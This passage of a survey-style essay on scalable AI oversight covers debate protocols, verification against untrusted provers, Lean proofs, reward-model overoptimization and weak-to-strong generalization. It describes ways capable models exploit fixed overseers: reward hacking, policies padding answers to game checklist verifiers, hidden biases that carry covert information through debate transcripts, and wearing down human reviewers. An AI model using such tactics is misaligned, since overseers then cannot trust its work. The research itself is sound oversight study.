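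### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem that emerged when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but was so large that nobody could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but that nobody knows how to factor, illustrates the problem. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no factors at all. The honest debater can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, and so knows that one of the two claims is false, but cannot say which. If it could always tell which claim was false, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

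Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could see through this trick. The physics arguments were harder to judge, because honest arguments, like dishonest ones, were long and depended on every step being right. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound and the other says it contains an error somewhere. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of a dishonest one, so a judge who inspects one step can rarely tell which kind it is. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 random steps finds the error about 1% of the time.

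They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could prove by writing out an argument for someone to check. The corresponding complexity class is MA, which is NP with randomness allowed in the checking. The judge is as capable as before, and the class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA only because the honest debater is limited.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, works within this limit. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads it and challenges one step, and a person judges only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and people answer a constant number of questions however long the argument is. Bob cannot lose track of an error, because every step is written down.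 But writing down every step may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep arguments short by changing Bob's task. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error.

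Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick on the next level, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding an error where neither of them can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest Alice if he has somewhat more computing power than she does. But Bob can also defeat true arguments by casting slight doubt on many steps. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if a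 sixth of all the studies are flawed. An argument that fails if any single step fails is much less stable. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, which is safe but unhelpful.

The "somewhat more" computing power that Bob needs can also be a great deal more. In the paper's formulas, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. In the drug example ρ is 4, so with ten levels her guaranteed reward is about one four-millionth of the maximum. Bob has to be accurate to within that margin, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the accuracy, so it increases by a factor of more than 10¹³. The method therefore suits arguments that are only a few levels deep or that hardly depend on any one claim.

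The main theorem in the first version of this paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, which shows that a guarantee against unlimited provers still depends on people checking its proof correctly.

### Doing without an honest debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs one of the two systems to be truthful, and they return to a single untrusted prover. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that this approach cannot work for some tasks that rely on human judgment. For example, if the result depends on a thousand human answers all being right, the verifier has to check all thousand.

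Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. To defend a false result, a prover must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers. If that fraction is 1%, 459 random checks catch the prover at least 99% of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten billion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless mistakes but does little for their own example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 clauses. A prover can hide one bad clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers. A verifier checking answers at random would need about 1,700 checks, on average, to find one of the three, which is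 more than the 1,000 it would take to check every clause once. Sampling can't reliably catch an error as small as a misplaced comma, and they mention such commas costing companies and governments millions of dollars.

The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* also differ in which provers they withstand. Some have statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. The most efficient have only computational soundness, which holds against provers that cannot break the underlying cryptography, so C matters again. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether it is prudent to rely on such assumptions while AI is bringing them under increasing scrutiny. Their examples are recent AI work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing belief about how hard certain logic problems are, and on the mathematical problem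 behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

Their alternative relies on the verifier controlling the computer that runs the AI. The verifier saves a copy of the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because it does not remember that question. This gives statistical soundness for robust tasks without cryptography.

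Guan and colleagues tested the method on tasks that required asking a simple image classifier, which stood in for human judgment, up to 67 million questions. The verifier asked the classifier only about 76 questions regardless of the task's size, and the chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. For the largest task, checking took about an eighth as long as doing the work directly, but for tasks with fewer than about seven million questions, checking was slower. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation alone. The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes anywhere that the verifier does not reset, so it would not cover an agent with internet access.

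Every one of these guarantees has conditions, but only some of them limit the cheating prover's strength:

| Method | Strongest cheating prover covered | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Unlimited | The task has an exact formula, and the random numbers are unpredictable |
| Original debate | Unlimited | An honest opponent plays optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Unlimited | An honest opponent can follow the argument, which is written out in full |
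| Prover-estimator debate | Somewhat weaker than the honest estimator | True claims have stable arguments (otherwise the judge rejects them too) |
| Single prover, statistical | Unlimited | The task is robust |
| Single prover, computational | Unable to break the cryptography | The task is robust, or the oracle has a simple algebraic form |
| Rewinding | Unlimited | The task is robust, and the prover keeps no memory between questions |

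### When the verifier is a person

Most of this theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study the case where a person carries out the checks and sometimes gets them wrong. They prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim can still be kept below a chosen level, whatever the AI does, if someone can supply two numbers for each round: how often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person makes an error.

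Freivalds' test detects a wrong matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so five tests let one through at most about 3% of the time. Suppose the person running the tests makes a mistake in one out of ten. A wrong product could then pass each test up to 60% of the time, and it takes six tests to bring the risk below 5%. But a correct product would pass all six only 53% of the time. If the person is wrong half the time, the bound on a wrong product passing rises to 100%, and running more tests doesn't lower it.

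The error rate also has to hold against every strategy the AI might use. A more capable AI may be better at making reviewers tired or careless, or at steering them towards the checks that people get wrong. If the error rate rises with C, the overseer is no longer fixed in the sense the proof requires. The people in the persuasion experiments, who could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, would not have met any useful bound. Zhang and colleagues did not measure human error rates, because their simulations used a second AI as the verifier. Whether the answers it accepted were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the pair of models.

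A correct verdict can also come with unwanted influence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win honestly while choosing the evidence that points to neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked it to settle. The paper proves that in doubly-efficient debate, a debater can shade its probability estimates by amounts too small for its opponent to challenge, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Over many rounds, these small biases can convey substantial information about something else.

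Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript carries, but they do not show that the judge comes to believe anything false. Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average bias over many rounds. Averaging over 10,000 rounds exposes a steady bias about 100 times smaller than one round could reveal, though the verifier has to do more work. Soundness protects the verdict on the question under debate, but the transcript may still influence other decisions its readers make later.

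### Lean and the mathematics of 2026

Proof assistants are the clearest working example of a fixed overseer. In Lean, the one most widely used in recent AI work, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to a proof that no person could have found, and fatigue and persuasion don't affect its result. Unlike the verifier in sumcheck, the kernel reads the whole proof, so the prover has to write everything out, as in doubly-efficient debate.

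On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical papers written by one of its internal models. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for "many, but not all" of them, but did not say how many, and warned that results without a Lean proof might have problems. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719.

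Li and colleagues do not say whether the three had Lean proofs. If they did not, the episode shows the advantage of formal checking, because a kernel catches sign errors inside proofs. If they did, the error must have been in the formal statement or in the part of the paper that Lean did not cover. Either way, people or other software had to find the error.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement expresses what they meant. Formal statements are easy to get wrong. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the obvious-looking formula a − b + b = a is false when b is larger than a. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever it concludes. Readers also need to check which axioms a proof uses, and Lean can list them.

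Even a correct statement may answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI produced a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, described the problem as apparently settled. But as Li and colleagues point out, the proof does not cover a fluid with no external force. Lean's kernel would accept the proof regardless of which question a reader cared about.

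Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, and it does not get harder when the prover becomes more capable. A famous conjecture may take a page to state and thousands of pages to prove. The kernel could contain a bug that a sufficiently capable system might find and exploit, so the prover's capability still matters somewhat in practice. Keeping the kernel small and running a second, independently written checker both reduce that risk.

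### Which tasks a fixed checker can cover

A fixed checker works against provers of any strength when people can state exactly what counts as correct before the prover starts, and when the evidence for a correct answer can be checked by rule. Mathematical theorems, outsourced calculations and the results of games meet both conditions. Software does too, if its specification is complete. A specification that only requires a sorting program to return a list in order is incomplete, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Rewarding a capable system for passing the check also rewards it for exploiting such gaps, and people have more chances to make mistakes in a longer specification.

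Some tasks that rest on human judgment can also have a fixed checker, if the answer depends on many separate judgments and no small group of them decides it. One example is summarising what thousands of reviews say about a product. Approving a contract, a medical treatment or a change to a safety system usually doesn't meet this condition, because one hidden fault can ruin an otherwise perfect result.

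These guarantees also don't cover predictions about the physical world. Lean can confirm that a bridge design meets its safety margin under a given set of equations, but not that the equations describe the bridge. In Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, a thirteenth-century proof checker would have had no law of thermodynamics to apply. Likewise, a formal proof that a plan is safe would cover only the causes of harm that people had written into the model.

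Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer, a good business strategy or an AI that shares its users' goals. Developers mostly judge these using ratings from people or from models trained to imitate those ratings, and no theorem of this kind limits how far a stronger system can exploit the raters' mistakes.

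## A fixed reward model under growing optimization

When nobody can formally define a good answer, developers usually train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers in place of human raters. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher. In the standard version, the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other, using the same formula that turns a difference in Elo ratings into a chance of winning. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

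The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a learned substitute for what people want. It is most reliable for answers like those in the model's training data. As the policy changes to earn higher scores, its answers become less like that data, and more of them score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. This is the best-measured case of a fixed overseer, because experimenters can freeze the reward model and optimize against it in small steps.

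### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every step, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model only to score the results.

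The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. In one best-of-n example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a good one about potholes. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

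The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from where it started. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this as the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If a policy always gives an answer that it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence and R(d) as the gain in gold score:

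best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. The first formula was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different faults in a proxy. Random noise in the scores wastes some of the optimization on answers that score well by chance. This lowers α, but under simple assumptions about the noise, it never makes true quality fall. Declines in true quality, and therefore β, come mostly from answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

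Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from the slower decline. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance.

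### Different limits from the same formula

With β fixed above zero, both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows. This is the fixed-overseer limit again, but here true quality falls below where it started instead of only levelling off. The result depends on the order of the limits. If β first shrinks to 0 while d is held fixed, R approaches αd, which then grows without bound as d does.

If α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Now suppose that developers improve the reward model as d grows beyond 5. If β halves each time d doubles, βd stays at 0.5, and true reward is always half of d. If β falls by only 29% with each doubling, true reward still eventually falls below zero, even though the reward model keeps improving.

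| d | β stays at 0.1 | β falls 29% per doubling | β halves per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | −120 | −16.6 | 20 |

These values only illustrate the formula. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach d = 5, and the halving of β is assumed rather than measured. Gao and colleagues found that β falls roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, but that trend cannot continue forever because β would eventually fall below zero.

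Under the reinforcement learning formula, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero only at e (about 2.7) times that distance. To keep up with growing optimization, β needs to halve only when d is squared, for example from 10 to 100, rather than each time d doubles.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a simple model to derive how optimization and comparison data should grow together, and tested part of the result. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. A developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by at most K in KL divergence. The best achievable gain then grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. They conclude that K should grow in step with log M. If K grows more slowly, the developer misses possible improvements, and if it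 grows faster, the policy may overoptimize.

Along this path, true reward rises in proportion to d, as in the last column of the table, but the amount of data required grows extremely quickly. Doubling d requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power, so a developer who started with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double d.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data are convincing evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. They located each peak using the gold model, which developers don't have, so their result gives the reward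 available to someone who knows when to stop optimizing.

### Whether a larger policy does more damage

The fixed-overseer argument is about more capable systems as well as more optimization, so it also matters how a larger policy fares against the same reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. On this evidence, overoptimization depended much more on how far the policy moved from its starting point than on its size.

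Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their laws may not hold for systems that can.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested a wider range and got a different result. The task was creative writing. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the higher-voted story counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The proxies, called judges, were smaller language models that read two stories and named the better one. "Answer-Only" judges learned to give the gold model's verdict immediately. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching the gold model's verdict.

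For about 460 steps, each policy wrote pairs of new stories, the judge compared them, and training made stories like the preferred one more likely. Every ten steps the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories, and they used the gold model's comparisons to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. In one set of runs, the judge stayed at 4 billion parameters while the policy ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion.

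| Policy size (parameters) | Peak under the Thinking judge | Lead of the Answer-Only judge at the peak, in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 |

Under the Thinking judge, the largest of the four policies reached the highest peak but started to decline first. Under the Answer-Only judge, larger policies did better. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, so the runs were too short to show whether it would have declined later.

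The declines look like overoptimization. In a run where the policy and the Thinking judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the later policy's story would beat the earlier one's only about 15% of the time when judged by the gold model.

This result may be compatible with the 2022 one. Gao and colleagues found that both policies peaked at the same KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked after fewer training steps. Both can be true if a larger policy moves further with each step. In 2022, however, the larger policy moved less per step, and the KL records from the 2026 runs are too incomplete to settle the question. The two experiments also used different tasks, training methods and kinds of reward model. Whatever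 its cause, an earlier decline is a problem for a developer choosing how long to train, because a schedule that was safe for a small policy may be too long for a large one.

The Thinking judges were also more accurate than the Answer-Only judges on pairs of human-written stories at every size tested, yet they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a Thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor measure of O, which depends on how the model judges the answers that a policy learns to write for it.

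Larger judges generally helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the highest gold rating under Answer-Only judges rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains continued after the judge was larger than the policy. Thinking judges improved less regularly with size, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

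The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than it looks. The gold model is an Answer-Only judge from the same model family, so it may share the preferences of the judges that ranked higher. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy had the same opening line. Readers would probably object to that repetition, so the policy may have been exploiting the gold model too.

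Other experiments have given mixed results on the effect of policy size. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical questions, with a fixed AI verifier marking each answer against a checklist. They compared its marks with those of three stronger models. With a weak verifier, all three rejected about 39% of newly credited checklist items early in training. This share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end, and by about the same amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a stronger verifier and the smallest policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

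Even the stronger verifier did not ensure better answers. The three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more false claims. A more accurate verifier cannot correct for faults that the checklist leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger models, by measuring how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour matches its behaviour when it can see the checklist. In all four main runs, the match was closest within 100 steps of the point where true reward peaked.

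In some settings, larger models exploit their rewards less. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding models have a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though none closes it completely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that work with images as well as text, though a 32-billion-parameter model still exploited its reward 11.9% of the time under the best conditions. But Canale cites an earlier result in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

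These results can all be true because capability has two effects. A more capable policy is better at finding the reward model's mistakes, but it is also better at doing the task, which is often the easier way to get a high score. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the task is and how many mistakes the policy can find. The toy function leaves out the second effect, since it assumes that oversight always gets harder as C rises.

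Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, and that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model, so making it larger raises both O and C, and the results provide little evidence about a fixed overseer.

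### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Developers can update the reward model as the policy changes. In iterated RLHF, they collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, optimize the policy again, and repeat. This is a modest version of what Christiano hopes for, a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β are the same every time. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

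R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. If developers retrain at regular intervals, so that every round covers the same distance s, the total becomes d(α − β log s), which grows without limit as d increases if s is short enough to keep α − β log s positive. The collapse disappears even though no reward model is better than the first, because each one only has to judge answers close to its own training data. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula must fail for very short rounds and that they have not tested its assumptions.

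Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. They repeated nearly every experiment eight times with different random seeds and compared three design choices:

- **Data:** The reward model could learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of them. Using all of them worked best.
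- **Reward models:** The policy could optimize against the latest reward model or a combination of all of them. Combining them made little difference at this size, but helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters.
- **Starting point:** Each round could start from the original policy, from the latest one, or from a mixture of the two. Starting again from the original was the most reliable.

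After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the original policy each time, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The reward models also became more accurate on the policies' answers. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every design.

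Policies that had overoptimized were hard to repair. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model was new each time. By then the policy's answers had become so uniform that further training had little to select from. Mixing in the original policy helped on average but did not repair the worst cases. A better overseer introduced late may therefore be unable to undo the effects of training against the earlier one.

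Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that distances add up from round to round, the arrangement that did worst in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. But each round in that experiment ran well past its peak, so the results do not show what would happen with short rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy avoids the damage but limits how far the policy can move.

Retraining can make a reward model worse, because the policy writes the answers that the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows mathematically that ordinary training ignores this influence. In a small simulation, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it, although the reward model was updated in each of the 4,000 rounds. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to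 represent what people wanted, and a larger one often helped substantially. The paper's remedy adjusts the policy's reward according to how its answers would change the reward model. In a test with a one-billion-parameter language model, a version of the remedy that could consult the true preferences beat standard training in 63% of decided comparisons, and a version that developers could use in practice won 55%.

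*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates small updates to the reward model and the policy. It reports that earlier algorithms of this kind also collapsed after some number of batches, and that a slight change to the policy update prevented this. Frequent retraining can therefore work, but how well depends on details that the simple formula leaves out.

In most of these experiments an AI model supplied the labels, which were correct by definition, but human labellers make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from the same people would not have fixed this error. Recursive reward modeling is meant to improve the labels by having AI systems help people judge. Without better labels, retraining can raise O only to the level of the labellers.

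## A fixed weak supervisor and a growing student

A model trained on flawed labels sometimes becomes more accurate than whoever supplied them. When the labels come from a weaker model, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The stronger model may already have learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do. If weak-to-strong generalization works reliably, a fixed overseer can train systems to do things that the overseer could not judge correctly case by case.

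### Measuring what weak labels bring out

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small AI model in place of the human overseer. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with its usual mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
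3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well a model of that size can do the task.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

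All the models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The researchers could therefore hold O fixed by keeping the same supervisor while they raised C over a very wide range.

### The same supervisor with larger students

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the effect of a larger student depended on the task.

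The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Even with the weakest supervisors, students many orders of magnitude larger recovered more than 20% of the gap. Larger students made better use of the same poor labels, so the PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students.

In the chess task, the student had to find the best move in a puzzle. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the PGR could exceed 40%, but it fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero, and students of every size had about the same accuracy.

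The third task was reward modeling, in which the student learned to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. The PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. This is the most worrying result for oversight, because developers use reward models to train other systems.

The gap between a student's accuracy and its ceiling can also grow without any change in PGR. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the PGR is 10%, a student with a ceiling of 70% reaches 61%, which is 9 points short. A larger student with a ceiling of 90% reaches 63%, which is 27 points short.

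Training on a weak supervisor's labels rewards the student for copying the supervisor's mistakes, even when it could answer correctly. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a student that always answers correctly agrees with only 60% of the labels, while one that copies every mistake agrees with all of them. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simple training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In the reward modeling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers.

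Burns and colleagues reduced the imitation by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The method gives the supervisor less influence, which helps if the student's confident answers are usually right. It would be a poor safeguard against a student that was confidently wrong in exactly the cases where the supervisor was right.

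Reward modeling improved with a different method, which first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations without telling it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30% and 40%.

### Training through intermediate students

The chess results suggest replacing one large jump from supervisor to student with several small ones. In the bootstrapping variant, the weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger student, that student labels data for a larger one, and so on. This is a joint path because the immediate supervisor improves along with the student, but the correct answers still enter the process only through the first, weakest model.

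Burns and colleagues bootstrapped through two intermediate model sizes before the largest model. In chess, this raised the PGR, most of all for large students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had without bootstrapping. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

They explain the difference by how the gap affects the PGR in each task. Smaller steps should help in chess, where the PGR falls as the gap widens, and should matter less where it does not. But smaller steps should help somewhat even when the PGR is the same for every gap. Suppose the first supervisor is right 40% of the time, the next three models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%, and each step recovers 10% of the gap. The students then reach 41%, 42.9% and 45.6%. The last has recovered about 19% of the distance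 from 40% to 70%, compared with 10% for a single jump.

The arithmetic assumes that each student corrects its predecessor's mistakes as well as it would correct those of a model trained on correct answers. The lack of improvement in reward modeling suggests that this assumption fails. A slightly larger model of the same kind may not correct the mistakes that the first student left uncorrected. Whether chains of overseers can avoid this depends on what each overseer gets besides its predecessor's labels, such as tools or time to deliberate.

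### The floor under the student's error

Experiments cannot make a student infinitely large, but researchers can calculate the limit for a simpler kind of model. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer neural networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. A network's strength is its width, the number of units in the first layer. A narrow network, the teacher, learns from correct answers, and a wider one, the student, starts from zero and learns only from the teacher's predictions.

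Error here means average squared error, scaled so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's error. If the teacher's error stays at 0.1, the student's can't fall below 0.0075, however wide the student is.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the errors for an infinitely wide student, and their formulas show where the floor comes from. Take the simplest case, in which the target has a single component, and suppose that teachers of a given width recover 90% of it on average. The teacher's error is then 0.1 and has two sources:

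- The missing 10% contributes 0.1², or 0.01. Every teacher of this width tends to have this shortfall.
- The other 0.09 is random variation. It depends on which random first layer the teacher happened to get.

The student learns the broad patterns in the teacher's predictions first and the fine detail later. Most of the random variation is in the fine detail, so stopping training at the right time leaves nearly all of it out. The shortfall is part of the broad pattern, so the student learns it too, and nothing in the teacher's predictions indicates that the true pattern is 10% larger. The student's error is therefore about 0.01.

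Most targets have several components, and the teacher misses a different share of each. The teacher's error is the average of these shares, weighted by component size, and the student's error is at least the weighted average of the squared shares. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the student's error is still at least the square of the teacher's error.

Improving the teacher lowers this floor quickly. Ignoring constant factors, the best case looks like this:

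| Teacher's error | Best student error | Share of the gap recovered |
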